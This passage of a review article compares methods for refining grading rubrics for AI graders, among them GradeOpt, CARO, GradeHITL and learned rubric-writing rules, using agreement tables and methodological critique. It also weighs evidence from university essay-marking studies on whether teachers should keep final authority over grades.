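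$$\psi = \frac{\max_{\hat{y} \neq y} \log P(\hat{y})}{\log P(y)}$$

and treats high values as confident errors. As printed, the formula does the reverse. If the grader gives a probability of 0.90 to a wrong score and 0.05 to the markers' score, $\psi$ is 0.04, but if it gives 0.90 to the markers' score and 0.05 to a wrong one, $\psi$ is 28. Dividing the probabilities without taking logarithms gives 18 and 0.06, which is the intended order, so this may be a misprint. In a test on one question, the selected batches gave higher and steadier agreement than random ones.

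The table shows Cohen's kappa on the test answers for the eight questions for teachers, with GPT-4o as the grader throughout.

| Question | Original rubric | APO | GradeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
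| Average | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Kappa rose on every question, and on question 2 it went from 0.56, which most people would call moderate, to 0.85. These are large gains for a change of wording. APO, which has no features specific to grading, achieved about four fifths of the average gain, so the benefit seems to come mainly from revising the prompt against graded answers, and much less from GradeOpt's particular method. The test sets had only about 50 answers each, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

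Question 4 improved from 0.09 to only 0.36. Just 7 of its 231 answers had the top score, which leaves about five in the training set to show what full marks require. Even after refinement, the grader matched the markers on 70% of the test answers, fewer than it would have matched by giving every answer the lowest score. Learning from graded answers generally has this weakness, because the errors on a graded sample provide little information about scores that markers rarely gave. A checklist, by contrast, can define an excellent answer before any student has written one.

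Chu, Shomer and colleagues also used GradeOpt on 252 high-school students' physics answers that markers had scored pass or fail on 11 items. Average kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.66. APO, the general method, reached 0.62, so it again accounts for most of the gain.

### Rewriting the whole rubric, even from one sentence

If graded answers show so much of what markers want, the experts' text might matter less than GradeOpt assumes. Harada and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with a method that is allowed to replace the entire rubric. The method, which runs the ten cycles of ten essays described earlier, is a simplified version of GEPA. It keeps one rubric instead of a pool and replaces it only if QWK rises on the validation essays.

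The three starting rubrics were the official guide for the essays, a shortened version of it, and a one-sentence instruction to rate the response's content on a scale of 1 to 6 (or 1 to 5 for the English test). The table gives QWK on the test essays. The paper's caption doesn't include the name of the model used to get these figures.

| Starting rubric | ASAP, unrefined | ASAP, refined | TOEFL11, unrefined | TOEFL11, refined |
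|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Shortened | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One sentence | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

On ASAP, the single sentence went from the worst rubric to the best after refinement, with QWK rising from 0.17 to 0.48. Its lead over the refined official guide is too small to mean much on 179 test essays, but the fact that it caught up matters because the original sentence didn't describe what a 2 or a 5 looks like. The model must have supplied the criteria from the graded essays and its general knowledge of what makes essays good. Still, 0.48 is not high agreement, and a teacher who wants an AI grader to rank essays reliably would need more.

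Learning from graded answers doesn't always improve a rubric. On the TOEFL11 English test essays, the official and shortened rubrics both ended slightly lower than they began. A candidate replaces the current rubric only if it does better on the validation essays, so any improvement there didn't carry over to the 1,100 test essays. Of the five models in the study, four improved on the official guide for ASAP, by up to 0.47, but only two did for TOEFL11, by up to 0.19. TOEFL11 scores have only three levels, so fewer essays get the wrong one, and Harada and colleagues wonder whether this leaves the model too few errors to learn from.

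The refined rubrics put key evidence in bold, end with a short summary table, and contain many rules of the form "if X is observed, assign score s". GradeOpt's rules take the same form. So when models revise rubrics against markers' scores, they also move towards explicit, observable conditions. This gives some support to the checklist view, although these rules usually assign a score directly instead of adding up points. The two views disagree mostly about where the conditions should come from.

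The running costs are low. Harada and colleagues spent about $25 on one model, Qwen3-Next, which covered all the tests and three runs from each of the three starting rubrics. It costs more to have people mark the 200 essays needed before the process can begin.

### CARO repairs one type of error at a time

GradeOpt and Harada's method both show the model a mixed batch of mistakes. Chu, Li and colleagues, who developed CARO in 2026, argue that this weakens the rules, a problem they call rule dilution. Suppose the AI grader gave a 1 to some answers in a batch that the markers scored 0, and a 0 to others that the markers scored 1. A single revision then has to make the grader both stricter and more lenient at the same boundary. The easiest wording that seems to do both is vague, such as an instruction to look for "sufficient analysis".

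In GradeOpt's own experiments, results on one question improved when the reflector saw eight errors at a time instead of four. This may seem to contradict the earlier finding, but both can hold if a larger batch contains more examples of each type of error. In that case, it would be better to show the reflector many errors of the same type at once.

CARO does this with the confusion matrix, where each cell that contains errors gets its own diagnosis. The batch of 64 answers described earlier had three such cells, and the largest held the 25 answers that got 1 point but deserved 0. (With more types of error, CARO takes the four most frequent.)

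The reflector receives examples of the 25 answers in that cell, along with the grader's reasons. One answer says that the students "understand it partially" and adds little about their work. The reflector also receives the full matrix, which shows what other errors are common, and answers that the grader scored correctly as 0 or 1 but with low confidence, which help to show where the boundary lies. It concludes that the grader treats phrases such as "some understanding" as enough for 1 point, and it proposes a rule that gives 0 to an answer that acknowledges partial understanding without specific examples from the student's work.

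The refiner turns each diagnosis into rules. It is also given the other types of error, so that fixing one boundary doesn't cause errors at the next. CARO then also writes a merged version that orders the rules by how many errors they address, starting with the rule about vague acknowledgments. Where two rules suggest different scores, the merged version specifies which rule takes precedence. For example, an answer that meets the condition for 0 but mentions a correct calculation still gets 0, unless it explains why the calculation demonstrates proportional understanding.

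The candidates for the next round include the existing prompts with each single-error rule added and with the merged version added. CARO chooses four by

$$\tilde{\kappa}(p) + \lambda \cdot d(p)$$

where $\tilde{\kappa}(p)$ is the candidate's kappa rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $\lambda$ is 0.3, and $d(p)$ is 1 if the candidate addresses a type of error that no chosen prompt covers yet, and 0 otherwise. Without this bonus, all four places could go to different wordings of the same repair. The process runs for up to six rounds.

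### How much CARO gains, and what it costs

Chu, Li and colleagues compared the original rubrics, GradeOpt and CARO on 24 scoring tasks from three collections. Two of the collections are the teachers' and physics answers from the GradeOpt paper, with slightly different numbers of answers. The third has five science questions scored from 0 to 4. Averaged over the collections, kappa was 0.22 with the original rubrics, 0.47 with GradeOpt and 0.56 with CARO. Accuracy was 0.51, 0.70 and 0.78, respectively.

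All three methods used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, to grade answers, and GradeOpt and CARO also used it to revise the rubric. Using the same model makes the comparison fair, but the results come from only one weak grader. The next table shows them beside the earlier GPT-4o results. The papers divided the answers separately, so only large differences between the two models are meaningful.

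| AI grader and rubric | Average kappa, teachers' answers | Average kappa, physics answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, original | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GradeOpt | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CARO | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, original | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, GradeOpt | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Switching from the small model to the large one while keeping the original rubric helped about as much as running GradeOpt on the small model, and more on the physics answers. So a better model can partly substitute for a better rubric. But refining the rubric helped the large model too, and on the teachers' answers it helped nearly as much as CARO helped the small one. Neither paper reports a run of CARO with GPT-4o, so CARO's advantage over GradeOpt might shrink or grow with a stronger grader.

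Some of the rise in accuracy is also less useful than it looks. On one physics item, accuracy was 0.27 with GradeOpt and 0.90 with CARO, but kappa was about zero with both. Nearly all students had the same score on items like this one. CARO apparently learned to give the common score more often but still couldn't identify the exceptions.

CARO needed about 8,000 model calls per task and cost roughly $2, compared with 40,000 calls and $5 for GradeOpt. It also converged faster. On another physics item, CARO's average accuracy was 0.69 after one round and 0.81 after six, compared with 0.58 and 0.64 for GradeOpt. GradeOpt's accuracy sometimes fell from one round to the next, as one would expect if fixing one type of error brings back another. CARO also had this problem on a science question about how a falcon sees its prey, where its first fix for under-marking led to new over-marking, which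 a later round reduced.

The saving of $3 is trivial compared with the time needed to grade the sample. For a typical question for teachers, both methods use about 180 graded answers for training and validation. At a minute per answer, one marker would need three hours to grade them, and these collections had at least two markers for each answer. The number of calls matters more to someone refining rubrics for hundreds of questions or using an expensive model.

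The most direct evidence on rule dilution is that the final best prompt came from a single-error rule, rather than the merged version, in 93% of cases. The published percentages correspond to 67 of 72 runs. However, single-error rules had more chances to win. Up to two compete with one merged version on pass/fail items, which have only two types of error, and up to four do on the longer scales. If all candidates were equally good, single-error rules would still win about 74% of the time. The finding therefore supports separate repairs, but less strongly than it would if the expected rate were 50%.

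The best rubric can still contain more than one rule. CARO adds to prompts that survived earlier rounds, so a final rubric can accumulate several single-error repairs. Merging the repairs all at once, with priorities and rules for conflicts, rarely helped. Chu, Li and colleagues present that merging step as a critical innovation, but their results suggest that CARO could drop it and lose little. They did find that the merged version won occasionally, in tasks where the types of error interacted strongly.

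### Do the errors really teach the grader anything?

All these methods assume that the new prompt works better because it corrects particular mistakes. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They optimised prompts for hard science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations, and in some runs they deliberately gave the optimiser wrong answers as the correct ones. If prompts improve by learning from errors, false corrections should make them worse, but accuracy did not fall significantly in any of the three tasks.

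Their explanation is that the optimiser mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step, avoid the answer "unknown", or stay within the length limit, and rarely draws a lesson from a particular question. The same could happen with rubrics. A refined rubric might help mainly because it explains the output format better or includes an instruction to use the whole scale, and a teacher could add such advice without any graded answers.

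*RubricWorld*, which comes partly from the group behind GradeOpt and CARO and compares several optimisers, shows signs of this. With the original rubric, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini matched the markers on only 7.8% of the test answers to the vinegar question. Giving every student the same score, whichever it was, would have matched at least 20%. A grader that does this badly must have some fault besides misjudging answers, such as using the wrong scale or returning scores that the program can't read. GradeOpt raised the figure to 35.2%, but part of that rise may have come from fixing such a fault.

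Even so, the results of Melcer and colleagues probably don't transfer fully to grading. A capable model may not need correct examples for a logic puzzle it can solve by itself, but it can't work out unaided that a group of markers gave full marks for mentioning the sun's angle. The markers' scores are the only evidence of the standard they applied, and the specific rules from GradeOpt and CARO look like attempts to describe that standard. The experiment also had little power to detect harm in the runs that used a validation set, with only five per setting. In the arithmetic task, wrong answers in the validation set did reduce accuracy.

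Researchers could easily run a control by shuffling the markers' scores among the training answers, refining the rubric as usual, and measuring how much of the gain remains. The papers on GradeOpt and CARO and the one by Harada and colleagues don't report such a test. It's reasonable to believe that refinement often improves agreement, but without this control it's less certain how much of the improvement comes from learning the markers' standard.

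The gains also depend on the grader. In *RubricWorld*, GradeOpt was the best method on five private short-answer questions with gpt-5-mini, raising accuracy from 73% to 83%. With Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, GradeOpt slightly lowered accuracy on the same questions, from 55.4% to 54.2%. APO raised it to 61.4%, so the smaller model could benefit from a revised rubric, but not from GradeOpt's.

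Learned rules can also affect each other. *RubricWorld* gives an illustrative example in which the same edit follows two different earlier edits to an essay rubric. After the first, the edit corrects 41 scores and spoils 10 that were correct, raising accuracy from 27.4% to 33.6%. After the second, it corrects 7 and spoils 23, lowering accuracy from 28.6% to 25.4%. A rule that worked in one version of a rubric may therefore do harm in another, so anyone who adds a rule needs to test the whole rubric again. Counting corrected and spoiled scores separately also helps, because a small rise in accuracy can hide many new mistakes.

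## The case for keeping teachers in charge of the rubric and the grade

Automatic refinement treats every difference between the AI grader's score and the markers' score as a mistake by the AI grader. Often it is, but sometimes the rubric doesn't cover the case. If the rubric for the vinegar experiment doesn't say whether a label on a container counts as missing information, an AI grader can give a point for it, a marker can refuse one, and both will have followed the rubric. Comparing their scores shows that they disagree but not who is right, because nobody has decided whether the label should count.

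Filling a gap in a rubric means deciding what the course should reward. In the physics exam, the rubric had no rule for students who calculate correctly with a wrong number from an earlier step. A lecturer who mainly wants to test method might give full marks for the later steps, while one who wants future engineers to check their results might not. An optimiser would copy whatever the markers did most often in the sample, so a habit that nobody chose would become a rule. If the markers were split, the optimiser might base the rule on an accidental difference between the answers. The person responsible for the assessment can choose a rule for a reason, and has to defend it when a student appeals.

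The markers' scores are human decisions too, and a teacher can read the learned rules before using them. But a teacher who only approves a finished list can't tell which rules came from a clear pattern and which came from three borderline answers. Supporters of teacher control therefore want people to examine the disagreements directly, and some also want a person to set every final grade.

### One round of revision by hand

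*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025) describes a refinement cycle that teaching assistants ran by hand in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana. Over one semester, about 100 students answered 36 text questions in their take-home assignments. Teaching assistants graded a random 25% of the answers (670), and six language models each graded a portion of the rest. Students didn't know who or what had graded each answer. The models' scores counted towards students' final grades unless the students asked for a human review.

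The assistants and lecturers discussed each question and drafted a rubric that listed the correct answer and the incomplete answers that might deserve partial credit. They marked some answers and adjusted the draft. GPT-4o then graded the answers that the assistants had already scored, and the team looked at where the scores differed. When GPT-4o repeated a kind of error, they reworded the criterion and ran it again to check whether the error was gone.

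Most revisions clarified ambiguous wording, and major changes were rare. One round of revision was often enough to remove most of the systematic errors. Poličar and colleagues chose not to keep revising until the scores matched perfectly, because that would have fitted the rubric to GPT-4o and to one sample of answers.

The team also had to decide how partial credit adds up. In one rubric, criteria A and B each cover half of the correct answer and are worth 0.5 points each, while criterion C gives 0.25 points for a less complete answer. A thorough student could meet all three and score 1.25 out of 1, so the rubric includes a formula for the final score.

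With the revised rubrics, five of the six models matched the assistants on 85% to 90% of the criteria. The smallest, Llama-8B, matched them on 75%. On the four hardest questions, most of the models gave clearly higher marks than the assistants did.

These figures don't show how much the revision helped. The paper gives no accuracy for the unrevised rubrics, and the team measured the final accuracy on the same 670 answers it had used to revise them. The prompts also included up to ten graded examples per question from this pool, which held only about 19 answers to each question. Unless the researchers left each answer out of its own prompt, the model was sometimes given the correct score for the answer it was grading. Of the 1,527 answers whose feedback students rated, 78% were fully correct, so a grader that gave every answer full marks would also have looked fairly accurate.

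A further test suggests that written criteria add something to examples. With only the rubric in the prompt, the models were stricter than the assistants, and with only the graded examples they were more lenient. With both, their strictness fell in between. Examples alone worked well enough for simple questions but much less well for hard and open-ended ones, probably because ten examples can't cover all the ways of answering them. If a teacher states the rule behind a decision, the model can apply it to answers unlike any of the examples.

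### Choosing the answers that people grade

If people can grade only a few answers by hand, it matters which ones they see. Xie, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Grade Like a Human*, have the AI grader score every answer with the current rubric first. A program then sorts the answers into score ranges and draws a sample with the same distribution. If a share $p_l$ of the answers falls in range $l$ and people can grade $m$ answers, the number drawn from that range is

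$$m_l = \lceil p_l \times m \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If half of the scores are in the lowest range and a teacher can grade eight answers, four come from there. Rounding up also guarantees at least one answer from every range that the AI grader used. The ranges depend on the AI grader's own scores, though, so if it over-marks most weak answers, the sample may contain too few of them.

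People score the chosen answers and explain their scores, a model rewrites the rubric, and the cycle repeats. Xie and colleagues tested this on six questions from an operating systems course in Hong Kong, with 40 answers to each. Three teaching assistants scored every answer, and their average score served as the reference. The table shows the mean absolute error in points. The questions have different maximum scores, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

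| Question | Assistants' detailed rubric | Revised from a random sample | Revised from a chosen sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.51 | 4.42 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 5.90 | 5.95 | 5.70 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 2.35 |
| 4 | 4.78 | 4.10 | 3.38 |
| 5 | 9.62 | 6.05 | 6.03 |
| 6 | 10.55 | 9.62 | 8.72 |

The chosen sample gave the lowest error on all six questions, but its lead over the random sample was sometimes tiny. On question 5, revising the rubric with the random sample gave nearly all of the improvement. The test apparently included the answers that people had graded for the revision, which would make both revised rubrics look more accurate than they are. Even the best results aren't good. On question 1, the average error was 4.05 points out of 19, more than a fifth of the scale.

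In this method, people supply scores and reasons, but a model writes the rubric. The rubric for question 1 shows why a teacher should check the model's work. The assistants had divided the 19 points among four items about how two scheduling methods handle jobs of different lengths. The model kept these almost unchanged and added five more, including up to 4 points for "demonstrating an understanding" of how the methods prioritise jobs and up to 1 point for a "basic understanding" of a related matter. The new items are vague and overlap with the old ones. Together, the items add up to 35 points, and the list includes no instructions for bringing the total back to 19. The error still fell from 4.51 to 4.05, so an optimiser that considered only agreement would have accepted this rubric.

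Revision made grading worse on most of six simpler questions from another computer science course. These questions had standard answers but no marking criteria, and on five of them the AI grader did better with the standard answer alone than with a generated rubric. On one question, the generated rubric raised the error from 0.78 to 1.67 points out of 5 and lowered the correlation with the markers' scores from 0.69 to 0.03. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model could already judge these answers and that the detailed rules interfered with its grading.

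### Letting the model question an expert

Markers who explain their scores may never mention the point that confuses the model. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces GradeHITL, a version of GradeOpt in which the model also generates questions for an expert to answer.

The model receives the rubric and some graded answers, then writes questions about unclear terms, details in the answers, or how fully an answer must express the key concept. For the question about shadows, the model might write, "What counts as an implicit understanding?" To save the expert's time, the system prioritizes questions about answers that the grader scored with low confidence. The expert answers the questions at the top of the list, and another model answers the rest.

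Some of these exchanges are unhelpful or even harmful, so GradeHITL filters them. It adds each question and its reply to the grading prompt for a set of validation answers, and discards the pair if it leads to wrong scores. Then a small neural network selects the two most useful pairs to give the reflector along with the grader's errors. Li and colleagues trained this network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when the revised rubric corrected a misgraded answer and −1 when it didn't.

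On six of the questions for mathematics teachers, average kappa was 0.37 with the original rubrics, 0.60 with GradeOpt and 0.67 with GradeHITL. GradeHITL's kappa was 0.63 when it picked pairs at random instead of using the trained network. Average accuracy rose from about 0.80 with GradeOpt to 0.82 with GradeHITL, or roughly one more correct score in each test set of 46 answers. The gain appeared on all six questions, so it may well be real, but it's small. It's unclear how much of it came from the expert, since Li and colleagues didn't test a version in which a model answered every question.

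The filter keeps an expert's reply only if it brings the scores closer to those the markers already gave, which is awkward for anyone who wants teachers in charge. Suppose the expert says that a vague mention of proportion should earn nothing, but earlier markers usually gave it 1 point. The filter would tend to throw out this ruling. GradeHITL can therefore use an expert to explain the existing standard, but not to correct it unless the teacher also regrades the affected answers.

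### Using comments that experts have already written

Teachers who write margin comments have already explained many of their decisions, so learning from those comments takes no more of their time. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, each criterion specifies when to comment, what concern to raise and when a neighbouring criterion applies instead, and includes examples of real comments.

Without a rubric, predicted comments scored an average of 2.90 on a 0-to-10 scale for how well they matched the reference comments across nine tasks. The average rose to 4.66 with the first inferred rubric and 4.93 after refinement. Most of the gain therefore came from writing the criteria down, and the rounds of revision added little.

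For seven of the nine tasks, models generated the comments from existing rubrics, so there was a definite rubric to recover. The refined rubrics raised the average score by 2.4 points on these tasks, but by only 0.6 on the other two, which used real reviewers' comments on essays and research proposals. Real reviewers may be less systematic, or may comment on things that no general rule predicts.

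For the research proposals, refinement expanded the rubric from five criteria to nine. The new criteria cover misplaced content, unclear wording and literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. All the comments came from a single reviewer, so the rubric may describe one person's habits as much as a shared standard. A department could read the nine criteria and remove any it doesn't endorse, which is much easier than finding the same habits in hundreds of comments. It would still have to decide how many points to deduct for each fault, because the method predicts comments, not grades.

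### Why some people want a human to set every grade

A clear rubric specifies what a grader should value, but someone still has to judge whether an essay's argument works. The stronger claim is that a person should make that judgment for every student, however good the rubric is. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026 by a Cambridge-led team of psychologists and AI researchers, offers evidence for this claim. The report uses the same 761 psychology assignments as the paper by Corsi and colleagues. The assignments came from 125 students at three universities, which had already marked them out of 100 in the usual way.

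The team gave the work to Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using 27 prompts. The prompts varied the order of grading, as Corsi and colleagues describe. Each prompt also contained no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric with a description of each level of performance. Finally, each left out the usual distribution of marks, included it, or included it with an instruction to counteract bias. The team chose the best prompt for each model and combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

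| University | Essays | Same degree band as the markers | Average difference in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

Weighted by the number of essays, the combined AI mark fell in the right band about 44% of the time. The rate for individual models and universities ranged from 35% to 65%. These results may be slightly too favourable because they include the essays that the team used to choose the prompts.

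The percentages look bad partly because most degree bands are only ten marks wide. If marks are evenly spread, two marks that differ by five will fall in different bands about half the time. An average difference of 5.2 marks would therefore cause many mismatches between two human markers too, but OpRaise had only one agreed mark per essay, so it couldn't count them.

The University of Cambridge's announcement, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, reports that the researchers attribute the gap between universities to the range of marks. Marks ranged least at Cambridge, where students wrote all the essays in supervised exams, and most at Manchester Metropolitan, where all the essays were coursework. A narrow range makes it easier to hit the right band, but it usually makes it harder to rank essays correctly. The AI also ranked essays best at Cambridge, with a rank correlation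 of 0.65 against 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan, so the range can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps exam essays are easier to grade than coursework, or one department marks more consistently than another.

### Marks pulled towards the middle

On average, every model gave essays that people had marked at 75 several points less than people did, and essays marked at 50 several points more. Prompts meant to prevent this did not remove it. Some of this pattern would also appear between two human markers, because a mark of 75 sometimes reflects a generous reading and a second marker would tend to give those essays less.

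The spread of the marks is better evidence of a fault, because two equally good markers should use about the same amount of the scale. On OpRaise's measure, where 1 means the AI grader preserves the spread of the human marks, the models scored between 0.47 and 0.82. A program could stretch the models' marks, but it would stretch their errors too, and with such modest rank correlations many essays would end up further from the human mark than before.

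The models also gave somewhat higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary or had more complex sentences. These features had almost no relationship with the human marks. The effects were small, but they would reward padding, and students who learned of them could exploit them.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues found the same compression in August in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026). They had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, using four prompting methods. In all but one case the models' average marks were higher than the human markers', according to Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026). The largest gap between averages was 16.1 marks out of 100, and on one essay a model and the human marker were 40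 marks apart. Overall marks agreed better than marks on single criteria, since combining seven marks evens out some of the errors. A student who used the criterion marks to decide what to work on could therefore get poor advice even when the overall mark looked about right.

OpRaise found that its models raised low marks and lowered high ones, rather than over-marking in general. Their marks matched the human marks in the upper 50s to low 60s, near the middle of each university's distribution. This is compatible with the bioscience study's result if the models in that study pulled marks towards a point above the markers' average. The bioscience study is also much smaller, and only one person marked each essay, so some of the 40-mark gap may be the marker's error.

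The rubric may be part of the reason AI marks are compressed. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that Kay and colleagues think models might handle very high and very low marks better if each bracket had a distinct description, because words like "good, excellent, outstanding" are hard to tell apart. This would be a reason to rewrite the rubric before giving up on AI grades. But OpRaise's prompts included a full rubric with descriptions of performance, and even the best prompt for each model left the marks compressed, so better descriptions may help but probably won't solve the problem alone.

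OpRaise's advisory board concluded that people must keep final authority over marks. It accepted AI for checking consistency and finding errors, with another human review if the AI and human marks differ widely. Some students in the project's focus groups said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. A more accurate model therefore wouldn't fully answer the board's objection to giving AI the final say, though OpRaise expects that AI systems could soon reach the accuracy that universities want.

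### The cost of human time, and markers' own inconsistency

Revising a rubric by hand takes time, but it is feasible in a large course because people need to grade only a sample of the answers. In Ljubljana, the assistants graded 670 of about 2,700 answers. At a minute per answer, that takes 11 hours instead of 45, plus time for discussion and mismatches. In a class of 20, though, grading a sample and revising the rubric could easily take longer than marking all the answers.

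If a person has to read every essay properly to set its final grade, the AI grader saves almost no marking time, though it may catch some mistakes. If the person only glances at the AI mark and approves it, the model has in effect set the grade. OpRaise warns that work pressure could lead markers to defer to AI in this way.

One compromise is to have people read only the doubtful cases, but these are hard to find automatically. Disagreement between models is a poor guide because they tend to make the same errors. In OpRaise's tests, at least two of the three models chose the same degree band for over 99% of the essays, even though their combined mark often missed the human band. Xie and colleagues instead had a model compare groups of graded answers and look for scores that seemed out of place. When they deliberately altered some scores, the model identified them with 62% to 77% accuracy,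 depending on the question. Teachers who rely on such a check would still need to read some of the unflagged answers.

Human graders are also inconsistent. Three assistants in Hong Kong gave the same answer 13, 10 and 10 points out of 15. In the simpler collection that Xie and colleagues used, one marker gave an answer full marks and another gave it 3 out of 5. When OpRaise had its models mark 100 essays repeatedly over five days, GPT-5.4 gave identical marks 84% of the time and Gemini 99%. Consistent marks can still be wrong, but if a teacher has decided how a rubric should treat borderline answers, an AI grader may apply that decision more evenly than a team of tired assistants.

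The case for human grades is weaker for short answers with settled criteria than for essays. Habibullah and colleagues, for instance, found that some AI graders agreed with human markers on computing exams about as closely as the markers agreed with each other.

Students may accept AI grades for some work if they can appeal to a person. In an anonymous survey at the end of the bioinformatics course, 42 students rated how appropriate it was for language models to grade their assignments. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.2 for how they had felt before the course and over 4 for how they felt after it. They also felt strongly that they should be able to request a manual review. Reviewing grades only on request takes far less work than having a person grade everything, but it mainly corrects marks that are too low, because students have little reason to report a mark that is too high.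 On the hardest questions in that course, most of the models erred in the students' favour.

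## Do rubrics written for human markers help AI graders, and does more detail help?

Rewriting a rubric, or refining it against graded answers, is worthwhile only if the wording affects how AI graders mark. The simplest test is to have a model grade the same answers twice, once with the rubric written for human markers and once with only the question. This doesn't show whether more detail helps, because a model may need a rubric but gain nothing from a longer one.

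### The markers' rubric against no rubric

Wang, Xia and colleagues made this comparison on all ten ASAP-SAS questions in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (2026). Their AI grader, Qwen3.5-9B, is small enough for a university to run on its own computers. It scored a fifth of the answers to each question, roughly 260 to 360.

The expert rubrics that come with the questions raised this model's QWK on six of the ten questions and lowered it on four, and the average rose from 0.49 to 0.55. The largest gain was 0.21. Three of the four losses were below 0.03, which chance could easily produce. On question 9, for example, the expert rubric reached 0.563 in the main test but averaged 0.526 over three ways of splitting the answers. The largest of the four losses was on question 3, where QWK fell from 0.397 to 0.317.

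Wang and colleagues blame wording such as "a thoughtful and thorough examination of the text", which they say trained markers can apply but a model can't. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing only those phrases.

### Learning how to write a rubric

GradeOpt and CARO learn rules for grading one question, while Wang and colleagues have a model learn rules for writing rubrics. These rules may not mention the topic of any question. They are added to a fixed starting instruction, which came in three versions. The shortest is a single sentence asking for a rubric. The next is a short paragraph telling the model to identify the key evidence and match it to score levels. The longest is a five-step procedure that also covers alternative phrasings and borderline cases.

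In each round, Qwen writes a rubric from the current instructions and uses it to score about 100 answers, giving brief reasons. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much stronger model, then groups the scoring errors by likely cause, looks for the gap in the instructions that led to each group, and revises the rules. Qwen writes a new rubric from the revised rules, and the program keeps the revised rules only if QWK rises on the validation set. The program stops after three revisions in a row fail to raise QWK. Most runs took three to seven rounds.

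The table shows QWK on the test answers. The last three columns give the result before and after learning for each starting instruction.

| Question | No rubric | Expert rubric | One sentence | Paragraph | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.698 | 0.781 | 0.761 → 0.793 | 0.677 → 0.779 | 0.742 → 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.431 | 0.642 | 0.574 → 0.708 | 0.477 → 0.733 | 0.519 → 0.519 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.317 | 0.392 → 0.469 | 0.260 → 0.473 | 0.338 → 0.448 |
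| 4 | 0.433 | 0.405 | 0.348 → 0.598 | 0.525 → 0.480 | 0.420 → 0.404 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.421 → 0.670 | 0.400 → 0.643 | 0.512 → 0.663 |
| 6 | 0.676 | 0.708 | 0.703 → 0.769 | 0.705 → 0.756 | 0.646 → 0.728 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.296 | 0.417 → 0.469 | 0.330 → 0.407 | 0.368 → 0.427 |
| 8 | 0.416 | 0.463 | 0.377 → 0.573 | 0.339 → 0.548 | 0.359 → 0.552 |
| 9 | 0.591 | 0.563 | 0.292 → 0.567 | 0.146 → 0.656 | 0.111 → 0.575 |
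| 10 | 0.427 | 0.620 | 0.260 → 0.578 | 0.293 → 0.483 | 0.315 → 0.648 |
| Average | 0.490 | 0.548 | 0.455 → 0.619 | 0.415 → 0.596 | 0.433 → 0.574 |

Before learning, the rubrics Qwen wrote for itself were worse on average than no rubric, and the five-step procedure did no better than the single sentence. Some of these early rubrics may have used the wrong scale, because the scoring prompt tells the model to use whatever scale the rubric defines, and none of the three starting instructions states the range.

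Learning raised QWK in 27 of the 30 runs, and a learned rubric had the best result on nine of the ten questions. The nine-of-ten count favors the learned rubrics, because it compares the best of three with a single expert rubric on each question. Rubrics learned from the one-sentence start beat both the expert rubric and no rubric on seven questions. Those learned from the paragraph also did so on seven, and those learned from the five steps did so on five.

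The learned rubrics also had an advantage over the expert rubrics because the program had fitted them to Qwen's errors on hundreds of graded answers. Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to explicit definitions and concrete boundary rules. But the learned rubrics probably differ from the experts' in length and layout too, so the experiment can't show that precision caused the improvement.

### Counting elements in a judgment of degree

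Question 4 asks markers to judge how far a student takes a "critical stance". When learning started from the paragraph instruction, it made the rubric stricter about which elements an answer must contain. The number of answers that the markers scored 0 and Qwen scored 1 fell from 51 to 9, but the number that the markers scored 1 and Qwen scored 0 rose from 11 to 82. The total of these errors rose from 62 to 91, and QWK fell from 0.525 to 0.480.

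Wang and colleagues attribute this to the starting instruction, which tells the model to list key evidence and score by it. Each revision could tighten the list but could not easily turn it into a judgment of degree. Students who had received a point from the markers for half-formed criticism then failed the stricter requirements. The five-step procedure also makes the model count elements, and its QWK on this question fell slightly too. The single sentence doesn't mention counting, and it led to the best result, 0.598.

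These results cover only one question, with a single run per figure. But repeated runs on question 1 varied by only about 0.01 to 0.02, so the lead of 0.12 over the paragraph is probably real. That lead supports the objection that a checklist can replace a quality with something easier to count. A rubric can still help on such questions, since the best one for question 4 beat no rubric by 0.165.

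### Short and long versions of the same essay rubric

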